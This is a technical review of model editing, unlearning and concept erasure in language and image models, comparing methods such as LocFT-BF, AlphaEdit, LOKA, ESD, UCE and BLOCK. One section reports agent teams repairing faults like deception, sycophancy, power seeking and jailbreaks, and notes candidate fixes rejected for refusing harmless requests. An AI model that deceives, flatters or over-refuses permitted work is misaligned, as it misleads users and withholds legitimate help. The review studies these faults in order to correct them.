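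Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers have not settled what else should change in a model after an edit. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its other beliefs after accepting a new one. Logic alone doesn't settle this. Suppose a model places the Eiffel Tower in France, and an edit changes its location to Rome. Placing the tower in Italy or placing Rome in France would each remove the contradiction, and only background beliefs make the first more reasonable.

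The typical edit also gives the model no evidence for the new fact. A sensible person would doubt an unsupported claim that the tower is in Rome, but an editing method is supposed to make the model accept any claim. It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs of its own or only reproduces those of the many people who wrote its training text.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model on partly synthetic data with known statistics, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal agent would believe after each edit. Suppose 70% of one college's graduates are architects, compared with 10% of people in general. If an edit adds the fact that someone attended this college, and nothing else is known about her, the model's probability that she is an architect should rise from 10% to 70%. The edited model did not meet this standard.

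The argument is most convincing for false edits, such as those in CounterFact, because nobody can look up what would follow from them. When the edit is true, such as a new prime minister, anyone can check the consequences, so the lack of a general theory doesn't excuse an editing method that gets most of them wrong.

### What earlier fine-tuning baselines did wrong

Editing papers have usually treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the Mirage study, attribute its poor results to the way those papers used it. In what they call a depth-first pipeline, the usual baseline trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole set repeatedly, making a small update for each fact or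 group of facts.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why it matters to return to earlier facts during training. Suppose both weights start at 0, one fact requires a = 1, and another requires a + b = 3. Training fully on the first fact gives (1, 0). Training on the second then raises both weights equally, to (2, 1), which breaks the first fact. A depth-first run stops at this point. If training keeps cycling through both facts, the next two rounds end at (1.5, 1.5) and (1.25, 1.75), and the weights approach (1, 2), which satisfies both.

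Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the order of training. They used FT-M to edit 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 with eight billion weights, training on one fact per step in both orders. General ability is the average score on five tests, including MMLU, arithmetic problems and translation.

| Training order | Edited facts | Rewordings | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
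| No edits | – | – | 57.3% |
| Depth-first | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3% |
| Breadth-first | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

They also tracked the facts in five groups of 200. At the end of the depth-first run, success was 96% for the last group but 51% for the first. After five breadth-first passes, every group was at 97% or above. This is strong evidence that later facts had been overwriting earlier ones.

General ability was still far below that of the original model. Averaging the gradient over a batch of facts before each step recovered much of the lost ability, but results on reworded prompts were slightly worse. Some baselines had other faults that changing the training order could not fix. FT-L, for instance, trains only on the last token of the answer and scored 0% in either order.

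Yang and colleagues then tested five choices of what to train in each of Llama's 32 layers. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the edited facts, which fits the earlier finding that causal tracing does not predict where an edit will work. General ability suffered least when they trained a single feed-forward matrix in a later layer, and for Llama they chose the value matrix in layer 22. The resulting method is called LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

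The table compares it with other editors after 3,000 edits to Llama 3. The models generated their own answers, without teacher forcing. WikiBigEdit contains real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Method | ZsRE edits | ZsRE rewordings | WikiBigEdit edits | WikiBigEdit rewordings | General ability after WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 98.9% | 73.8% | 56.9% |
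| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 72.7% | 65.4% | 58.0% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 57.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 64.7% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 23.6% |

LocFT-BF also took only 0.27 seconds per ZsRE edit, compared with 12.3 for AlphaEdit. In the largest test, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights. The model got 99.8% of the edited facts right, but only 57.6% when the questions were reworded. Its score on general ability fell only slightly, from 64.8% to 62.5%.

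The claim that LocFT-BF beats sequential editors needs some qualification, because it returns to every fact on each pass, whereas a sequential editor such as AlphaEdit makes each change once. To add new facts later, Yang and colleagues suggest adding them to the full list and fine-tuning again. If the time grows in proportion to the number of facts, a single run with 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Building up to 3,000 by rerunning after every new fact would take two weeks in total. Adding the facts in batches of 100 would take only three and a half hours in total, which seems practical for most updates.

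The tests also do not cover portability or neighbouring facts. On CounterFact, the method succeeded on only 33.2% of the reworded prompts with Llama and 11.8% with Qwen. Many of these prompts have irrelevant text before the question, and Yang and colleagues report much better results after adding such text to the training examples.

### The argument that editing weights does inherent damage

Ren and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion about changing weights. They compared editing methods with selective contextual reasoning (SCR), a retrieval method that three of them had proposed earlier. Like LightEdit, SCR keeps new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 after sequential editing with the full ZsRE dataset.

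| Method | Edited facts | Rewordings | Locality | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME, MEMIT and MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The locality column has the fault that Liu and colleagues describe, since even the unedited model scores only 14.3. SCR's advantage on consequences is more persuasive. It scored more than five times as high as AlphaEdit, although it still got over half the consequences wrong. It also did better on events, where a single report can change several related facts at once.

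Ren and colleagues explain the damage by the geometry of a model's internal vectors. Take the vectors that a layer produces for n texts, subtract their average and find their principal directions. The vectors vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others, which the paper calls dimensional collapse. If σₖ is the singular value for direction k, the typical size of a vector along it is σₖ/√n. An edit that changes a vector by cₖ in this direction has a relative effect of

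Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 5 of Llama 3.1, measured over 100,000 texts, the usual signal is about 0.61 in the strongest direction and 0.00000001 in the weakest. A change of 0.001 is about 0.2% of the usual signal in the strongest direction but more than 90,000 times that in the weakest. If repeated edits change the signal in the same direction, Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues argue that later layers pass these distortions on until unrelated knowledge and reasoning fail.

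The calculation is correct, but a large relative change in a direction does harm only if later layers depend on that direction, and they may not depend on one that normally carries almost no signal. The paper itself describes Rₖ as a measure of risk that doesn't by itself predict failure. Its further evidence is that reliability and locality fell as Rₖ rose for ROME and MEMIT. But both Rₖ and the damage grow with the number of edits, so this correlation can't show that one causes the other.

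The measurements for AlphaEdit count against the theory. In the reasoning version of Llama, one edit with either AlphaEdit or ROME raised Rₖ above 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions, at six of the seven layers that Ren and colleagues list. After 100 edits, the model's average score on mathematics tests had fallen from 53.5% to 0 with ROME, but was 53.1% with AlphaEdit. Rₖ is nearly the same for both methods after one edit, so it can't explain why only ROME later ruins the model. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and don't reject parameter editing altogether.

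AlphaEdit's mathematics result is also an exception to Ren and colleagues' broader claim that parameter editing consistently damages core abilities. The claim does not cover corrected fine-tuning, because they tested neither FT-M nor LocFT-BF. They tested FT-L, which fails in either training order, and AdaLoRA, a form of adapter training. They used both depth-first, editing one fact after another. When Yang and colleagues changed only the order, AdaLoRA's success on ZsRE rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. The near-total failure of fine-tuning in Ren and colleagues' tests therefore probably comes from the depth-first method.

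### Retrieval at scale and its limits

The largest comparison of editing, fine-tuning and retrieval comes from Thede and colleagues (2025), who built WikiBigEdit, a set of more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, from successive versions of Wikidata. LocFT-BF was tested on only 3,000. Specialised editors could not handle updates on this larger scale. Retrieval gave the most accurate answers but took more computation per answer, and continued fine-tuning with adapters also outperformed the editors. This supports the view that editing papers underrated fine-tuning. But WikiBigEdit came out before LocFT-BF, and Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with retrieval, so these studies do not show whether LocFT-BF or retrieval is better.

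Whether training a model on a fact takes less computation than retrieving it depends on how often people ask about it. Reading a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so five training passes over a fact take about as much as reading it in 15 answers, or in fewer answers if the developer trains only a late layer. Storing the fact in the weights would therefore take less computation if it comes up thousands of times a day, but more if hardly anyone asks about it. A retrieval system also has to search its documents for every question, including those that need no update, and Ren and colleagues measured slower answers with SCR.

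Retrieval also depends on the documents it finds. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, giving the unedited model a passage with the old answer cut its share of correct choices by more than half. A company that keeps several versions of a policy needs to remove the outdated ones or mark them clearly.

Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights. If the search fails, or someone runs the model without the document store, the model can still give its original answer. This is a greater problem when the goal is to remove private information, such as a leaked address, than when it is to update a fact, such as who is prime minister.

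## Can editing delete knowledge, and can either method align behaviour?

Model editing can change a model's answer about where the Space Needle is to Paris. It can also replace a woman's address with "I don't know", so several researchers have tried it as a form of unlearning. Others have tried unlearning and editing on behavioural faults, such as toxic replies, which have no single answer to replace.

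### Refusals, dummy words and false answers

In May 2025, Li and colleagues compared five editors with four unlearning methods on two seven-billion-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In one task, the models had to forget 40 questions about real authors and world facts, whose answers they had learned in pretraining. In the other, they were fine-tuned on questions about invented contracts and then had to forget 20 of those questions. Every edit replaced the old answer with a refusal. The table shows word overlap with the right answers, out of 100, first for the questions to forget and then for the questions to keep. Before unlearning, the models scored 82 and 86 on the world facts and 100 on the contracts.

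| Method | Facts, Llama 2 | Facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama 2 | Contracts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 30 / 62 | 0 / 52 | 25 / 80 | 22 / 76 |
| Preference training on refusals | 36 / 45 | 3 / 43 | 18 / 86 | 0 / 6 |
| WISE | 28 / 76 | 5 / 13 | 68 / 94 | 5 / 36 |
| AlphaEdit | 8 / 69 | 26 / 66 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 12 |
| ROME | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 |

ROME ruined both models, and GRACE (not in the table) barely made them forget anything. Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong alternatives to unlearning, particularly for facts from pretraining. That is true of Llama 2, where AlphaEdit also withstood rewording best. Its score on the forgotten facts rose only from 8 to 14. But on Mistral, WISE lost most of the facts it should have kept, and gradient difference best balanced forgetting and retention. On the contracts, AlphaEdit lost most of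 the answers it should have kept in both models.

Joining several questions into one and editing in a single refusal for all of them made ROME and MEMIT perform much better. Merging 80 questions in groups of five left only 16 edits, so the weights changed less. On a scale where 2 is ideal and 1 means the model either forgot nothing or lost everything, the two editors then scored 1.62 and 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64. This works only for deletion, because many questions can share a refusal but not a new fact.

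Less overlap counts as better forgetting in these scores, so they can't show whether a model resembles one that never learned the facts. Hossain and Kagal (2025) made that comparison on TOFU in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using a Llama 2 model with 20 authors to forget. They tested ROME, WISE and IKE with three replacements for each answer: the word "dummy", a false answer, and an evasive reply that GPT-4 wrote.

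Their test of forgetting compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers on each of the 400 questions about the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these values for the edited model and the reference. If 60% of one model's values and 52% of the other's lie below some point, the gap there is 0.08. With 400 questions per model, a largest gap above about 0.096 gives a p-value below 0.05, and the edited model fails.

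| Model | p-value | General ability | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, remaining authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1 | 0.61 | 41 | 98 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.12 | 0.15 | 4 | 9 |
| IKE, false answer | 0.25 | 0.47 | 42 | 29 |
| WISE, false answer | 0.0000009 | 0.60 | 98 | 98 |
| Gradient difference | below 10⁻²⁴ | 0.59 | 0.2 | 47 |

Only ROME with "dummy" and IKE with false answers passed; none of the four ordinary unlearning methods did. ROME matched the reference on the tested statistic but not on word overlap, and it destroyed most of the model's other knowledge. With the longer replacements, it often left the model unable to produce any answer. IKE came closer to the reference on the forgotten authors, but it also damaged answers about the others, and it works only through the prompt. WISE kept the model's abilities because the software did not apply its edits while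 the model was generating text, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

### Why a replaced answer is weak evidence of removal

An edit can change a model's answer while leaving the old association in the weights. Patil and colleagues (2023), whom Hossain and Kagal cite, tried to delete facts with ROME and MEMIT but could still recover them from the model's internal vectors and by rewording questions.

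ROME changes only one direction of an association, so an edit that replaces the answer to "Where does she live?" may not affect the answer to "Who lives at this address?" Even a convincing replacement can be wrong for data removal, because there is no particular reason to expect a model retrained without her data to say "dummy" or to give the same false address every time. A false address could also send strangers to someone else's home.

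A refusal avoids that harm, but a claim of removal would still need a relearning test, which neither comparison of editors ran.

### When edits and deletions conflict

The woman with the leaked address may also have changed jobs. The developer then has to delete one fact about her and update another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, studied what happens when one training run tries to do both. Editing lowers the loss on new answers, while gradient ascent raises it on old ones. They say the two tasks conflict when their gradients satisfy

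∇L_edit · ∇L_unlearn ≤ 0

For example, let the editing gradient be (3, 1) and the unlearning gradient be (−2, 1). Their dot product is −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on editing alone lowers the editing loss by about 1.0, and a step on unlearning alone lowers the unlearning loss by about 0.5. A joint step follows the sum of the gradients, (1, 2). It lowers the editing loss by only 0.5 and doesn't lower the unlearning loss.

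Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients must conflict when the two datasets are similar enough. In the extreme case, where both contain the same examples, one gradient is exactly the negative of the other. In an experiment on TOFU, the gradients conflicted in most training steps, and more often when the edits and deletions concerned the same authors. Without a remedy, training favoured the edits at the expense of the deletions.

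The proposed remedy, LOKA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains several replacement copies of one layer. It groups related facts by their internal vectors and trains one copy for each group, or separate copies for editing and unlearning if the group's gradients conflict too often. When a question arrives, a small classifier predicts whether it concerns an update. If it does, LOKA swaps in the closest copy.

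On Llama 3 with eight billion weights, LOKA reached a word overlap of 96 on the edited answers and 75 on rewordings, compared with 37 and 34 for a method that trains on both tasks together. The deletion results are harder to believe. The original model's overlap with the right answers was only 39 even for the authors it was supposed to remember, about what Hossain and Kagal's reference model scored on authors it had never trained on, so there may have been little knowledge to delete. Zhang and colleagues also count a lower score on a membership inference attack as better, and LOKA scored 0.24. But 0.5 is chance, so the attack's verdicts would be right more often than not if they were reversed.

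Separate storage prevents edits from undoing deletions. But it only suppresses the output, because the original layer still contains the address and anyone with access to the files can restore that layer.

### Learning only from bad examples

Unlearning looked like a cheap way to align a model because bad examples are easier to collect than good ones. A company can log toxic replies, for instance, without paying anyone to write better ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) proposed training on these bad examples alone. Its loss has three parts: gradient ascent on the harmful answer, ordinary training on a random, unrelated answer to the same prompt, and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on normal text. The paper reported better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard preference training of the time, with 2% of its computing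 time.

The saving is plausible because that kind of preference training first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, then has the main model write many answers for the reward model to score. But direct preference optimization also skips both steps. By the rule of six operations per weight and token, it takes about 16 operations per weight for each token position in a pair of equally long answers, including the operations for the frozen copy. The three parts of the unlearning loss take about 20 if the texts are equally long. Compared with direct preference optimization, unlearning therefore saves the work of collecting good answers but probably doesn't reduce computation.

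Later work has been more selective about what to unlearn. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) compares gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO with both kinds of preference training. It finds that some negative examples help alignment much more than others, so it selects and weights them. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) looks for the training responses that led to a bad output. It uses gradient ascent to reduce their influence on the reward model, then fine-tunes the main model on the affected prompts only. This should take less computation than repeating the preference training, since those responses are a small part of the data.

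Training on negative examples teaches a model what to avoid, but not what to do instead. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) includes several models' continuations of an angry demand not to be touched. The original model and one of the unlearned versions both continued with an insult. Another unlearned version produced a garbled refusal to discuss touch. That refusal would count as a success on a toxicity score, although the model seems to have learned to avoid the wrong thing.

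### Editing the weights against toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, tried to remove toxicity without training. They ran pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through a model and subtracted the internal vectors of one from those of the other. After taking out the average direction of ordinary text, they found the main directions of the remaining differences. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edit to a feed-forward layer's value matrix is

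W′ = (I − P)W

where W, as in ROME, turns a column of coefficients into the layer's output. Suppose the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer would output (2, 1). The component along the toxic direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the edited layer outputs (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.8, −0.6).

The edit reduced toxic output and needed fewer examples than direct preference optimization, but the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Some damage is to be expected, because the edited layer can no longer write anything in the removed direction, whether the text is an insult or a moderator's report about one. The method limits this damage by first excluding the average direction from what it removes, since that direction matters to nearly all text.

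### Does preference training only suppress?

The evidence that preference training can leave a model's capacity for toxic output intact comes largely from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites. The earlier study found feed-forward values in a small GPT-2 model that promote toxic words. Direct preference optimization made the model less toxic but hardly changed these values. Instead, it shifted the model's internal vectors so that they no longer activated the keys that trigger those values. When the researchers strengthened a few of those keys, the toxicity returned.

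This is good evidence of suppression in that model, but it doesn't favour unlearning, because common unlearning methods often leave the target in place too. In Xiao and colleagues' relearning test, for example, RMU lost most of its effect on the hazardous questions. NPO is itself preference training without the preferred answer. A developer can learn more from a relearning test than from whether a method is called unlearning.

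Removal may also be the wrong aim for toxicity. A moderator needs a model that recognises insults, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that filtering toxic text out of the training data has sometimes made models easier to prompt into toxic output. Reliably suppressing toxic output may be the better goal.

### Automated repair of known faults

The broadest recent test of repairs to finished models is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which appears on Anthropic's alignment blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It follows *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), in which an agent of the same name used fine-tuning to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for training methods to fix ten faults, including deception,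 jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The faulty models had two to seven billion weights. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

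closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 closes a fifth. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is 0.32 in this example and zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers then tested the leading methods on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not known about. They also used Petri, a program that uses one language model to try to provoke the fault in another over several turns of conversation.

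According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The top-ranked method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The Petri results also improved in almost every case. These results are much better evidence than a score on the training benchmarks alone. The agents beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers, but the humans had one attempt, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150.

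Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers, 28% preference training, and 14% self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs under better conditions. Nearly all the proposals against power seeking used preference training. For sycophancy, the winning method pushed the model's internal vectors away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the model to match the answers it gave in that state. It closed 26.4% of the gap. When the researchers allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, the best result was 6.0%, and adding a distillation loss raised it to 18.7%. Each figure comes from one run on one model, but the differences suggest the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of data.

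Most of this work is fine-tuning. The method closest to unlearning is an "unlikelihood" loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. 19% of the methods added it to make such tokens less probable. It lowers a token's score in proportion to p, so the push weakens as the token becomes less probable, which avoids gradient ascent's main fault. The method closest to editing appeared in the work on jailbreaks, where agents combined fine-tuning with changes to the internal direction that controls refusal. Nobody compared the repaired models with retrained ones or ran a relearning test, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive long training on other tasks. The results therefore show that behaviour improved, but not that knowledge was removed.

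The fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be. The researchers rejected a method only if a score fell clearly outside the margin of error, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Anthropic's summary therefore goes too far in saying that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

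The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training data. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best set of roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap in Petri's tests of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. That is very few examples for such a result, but the result doesn't show that they could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

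### Why behaviour is harder to specify than a fact

Anyone can check an edit to a fact by seeing whether the model gives the new answer, but an instruction such as "Don't be sycophantic" has no single right answer to check. The model should disagree if a user says that Paris is the capital of Italy, but agree if the user corrects a real mistake. The same reply, such as "You're right", could be sycophantic in the first case and appropriate in the second. A list of bad answers can't define sycophancy, because whether an answer is sycophantic depends on the situation and on what is true.

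A single label, such as deception, can cover several faults. Chen and colleagues distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and warn that a repair for one may not work on the other. They chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones, so they showed success only on lying under pressure. They also found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a repair that generalised.

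A developer also has to specify what the model should keep doing, such as answering harmless requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed because they refused too often.

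Chen and colleagues could add the check because they had foreseen the problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry about errors nobody foresees. They argue that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so people and automated researchers could miss the same systematic mistake and wrongly conclude that a model is aligned. This is much less of a problem for the ten faults because each already has benchmarks. A fault that people have only just noticed, or that appears once in a million conversations, has none, so a developer has to work out what counts as an instance of it before starting unlearning or editing.

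## How are concepts removed from image generators?

An artist who wants an image generator to stop imitating her style can't list every training image it learned the style from, because other people's copies and imitations may have contributed. Work on image generators therefore mostly aims to remove concepts, and the developer usually starts from a name such as "Van Gogh" instead of a forget set.

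Leaving a concept out of the training data takes a lot of computation and can fail. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators with public weights. Training version 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 processor-hours. In a test with 4,703 prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of version 2.0's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

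### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise. During training, the program compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers and adds random noise, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy array and the caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often for about 50 steps, before a decoder turns the array into a picture. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

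guided prediction = ε(x) + α [ ε(x, c) − ε(x) ]

Here x is the current noisy array, c is the prompt, ε is the model's noise prediction, and α is a number above 1. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, α = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.0. Removing this noise moves the image toward what the prompt describes.

### Training away from a concept

The method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), turns this guidance around. They keep a frozen copy of the model with predictions ε₀ and fine-tune a second copy so that its prediction for the unwanted concept c matches

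target = ε₀(x) − η [ ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x) ]

where η is the strength of the erasure. With the same two predictions and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2), or −0.4. It lies on the other side of 0.2 from the concept. Setting η to 0 would give 0.2, as if the prompt were empty. Once the model has learned the target, guidance with α = 3 produces 0.2 + 3 × (−0.4 − 0.2), or −1.6, where it used to produce 2.0. (This assumes that the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2.)

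The loss is the squared distance from the target, so it can't fall below zero. This gives training a natural stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks. ESD also needs no supplied images, because the model makes its own partly denoised images from the concept's name. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 training steps with one image each.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends changing different weights for different concepts. Its ESD-x method changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. This removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and hardly affects other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help produce a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. It suits nudity better because a model can draw nude people without being asked, but when used on Van Gogh it also removed parts of other painters' styles.

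### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a formula. In cross-attention, each token of the prompt arrives as a vector c. One matrix turns c into a key, which determines the parts of the image that the token affects, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the token contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes both matrices. For each matrix it looks for the new weights W that minimise

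sum over E of ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + sum over P of ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, E is the list of concepts to erase, P is the list to preserve, and c* is the vector for a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. UCE finds the exact solution using the same least-squares derivation as MEMIT.

The edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts at once. The researchers erased up to 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the model on ordinary captions using two metrics. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so a lower FID is better.

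| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Quality held for edits of up to about 100 artists but had collapsed by 500. P contained those of the 1,000 artists who were not in E, so larger edits also had fewer protected concepts, which may have made the collapse worse. A successor, *Empty SPACE* (2026), repeats a similar closed-form update to obtain a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

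### A method for newer generators

Newer generators differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ways that affect concept removal. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model's noise schedule disrupts the predictable sequence of steps ESD relies on. Other recent generators aren't diffusion models. Infinity, for example, predicts image tokens, as a language model predicts words, and works from a coarse version of the picture to a fine one.

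Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, intervene before any of these differences arise. Their method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that carries the prompt's vectors from the text encoder into the image generator. They first train a substitute for this layer, called a transcoder, to give the same outputs by adding up separate features. Only 32 features are active for any token, which makes it easier to find the ones that a concept uses. To remove Van Gogh, BLOCK looks up the features that his name activates, pairs each with a feature that the empty prompt activates, and sets

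new output vector = (strength of the paired feature ÷ strength of the original feature) × paired feature's output vector

Suppose the name activates a feature with strength 2, and the empty prompt activates the feature's partner with strength 1. The feature's new output vector is half of its partner's, so when the name activates the feature with strength 2 again, the result is what the empty prompt would have produced.

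Training the transcoder took 11 to 101 minutes, depending on the generator, and each removal then took about a second or less. BLOCK redirects the same features whether requests arrive together or one at a time, so ten separate removals give the same model as one batch. Repeated UCE edits did increasing damage, as sequential edits did in language models. BLOCK also scored higher when each method removed all ten styles at once.

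Kumar and colleagues measure removal by generating images with prompts that name the style and reporting the share in which a classifier no longer recognises the style. The table also gives this share for the unmodified generator, calculated from the classifier's accuracy on that generator's images.

| Generator | Unmodified | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% |
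| Flux | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Infinity, 2 billion weights | 61.2% | 68.6% | 86.8% |
| Infinity, 8 billion weights | 36.8% | 76.8% | 85.4% |

The extra column shows that UCE has no measurable effect on style in Flux. UCE seems to remove two thirds of the style only because Flux seldom produced a recognisable style in the first place. BLOCK's lead is real, but part of its 88.6% is also due to the generator. For objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed more than BLOCK (84.5% against 68.0%), while BLOCK kept more of the other objects recognisable (93.0% against 82.2%).

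BLOCK's performance also depends on the transcoder's training data. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on only five of the ten styles, removal on Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 71.2% for those five and 52.6% for the others. A developer who is asked to remove an obscure artist's style may therefore have to retrain the transcoder first.

### Why removing one concept damages its neighbours

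Suppose a developer has to remove German Shepherds but keep the Malinois, a similar-looking breed. For simplicity, let text vectors have two components, with "German Shepherd" at (1, 0) and "Malinois" at (0.8, 0.6). The smallest change to a cross-attention matrix that shifts the output for "German Shepherd" by r also shifts the output for "Malinois" by 0.8r, because their text vectors point in similar directions.

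Adding the Malinois to UCE's list of concepts to preserve reduces the shift in the Malinois output to zero. The matrix then has to change more in the remaining direction, and the output for a third concept at (0, 1), which previously did not move, shifts by −1.33r. Real text vectors have hundreds of components, which leaves more room for an edit, but UCE still protects only the concepts on the list.

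Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, measured how erasing one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 damages similar ones. After ESD removed the German Shepherd, a classifier recognised the breed in none of the images generated from its name, and recognised the five most similar breeds in only 20% of the images generated from their names. When ESD removed the yellow iris, the figure for the five most similar flowers was 6%. Most of the methods they compared began to damage another concept once its similarity to the erased one passed 70%.

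FADE, a method from Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, automatically finds a target concept's neighbours, the concepts most similar to it. It generates pictures of many concepts, averages the image vectors for each, and selects the concepts closest to the target. It then trains a low-rank adapter with three losses: one separates the target from its old predictions, another moves it toward a neutral concept, and the third keeps the neighbours' noise predictions from changing. The researchers report that FADE improves retention by at least 12% over earlier methods. The neighbours form a retain set chosen for difficulty, which seems a better test than the usual check on cars or cats, because editing a dog breed is unlikely to affect those.

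Other benchmarks found the same kind of harm. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested over 100 concepts and found distorted images and lower quality for concepts that weren't targeted for removal. *CRCE* (2025) attributes the problem in ESD to its loss function, which covers only the target concept and not related ones.

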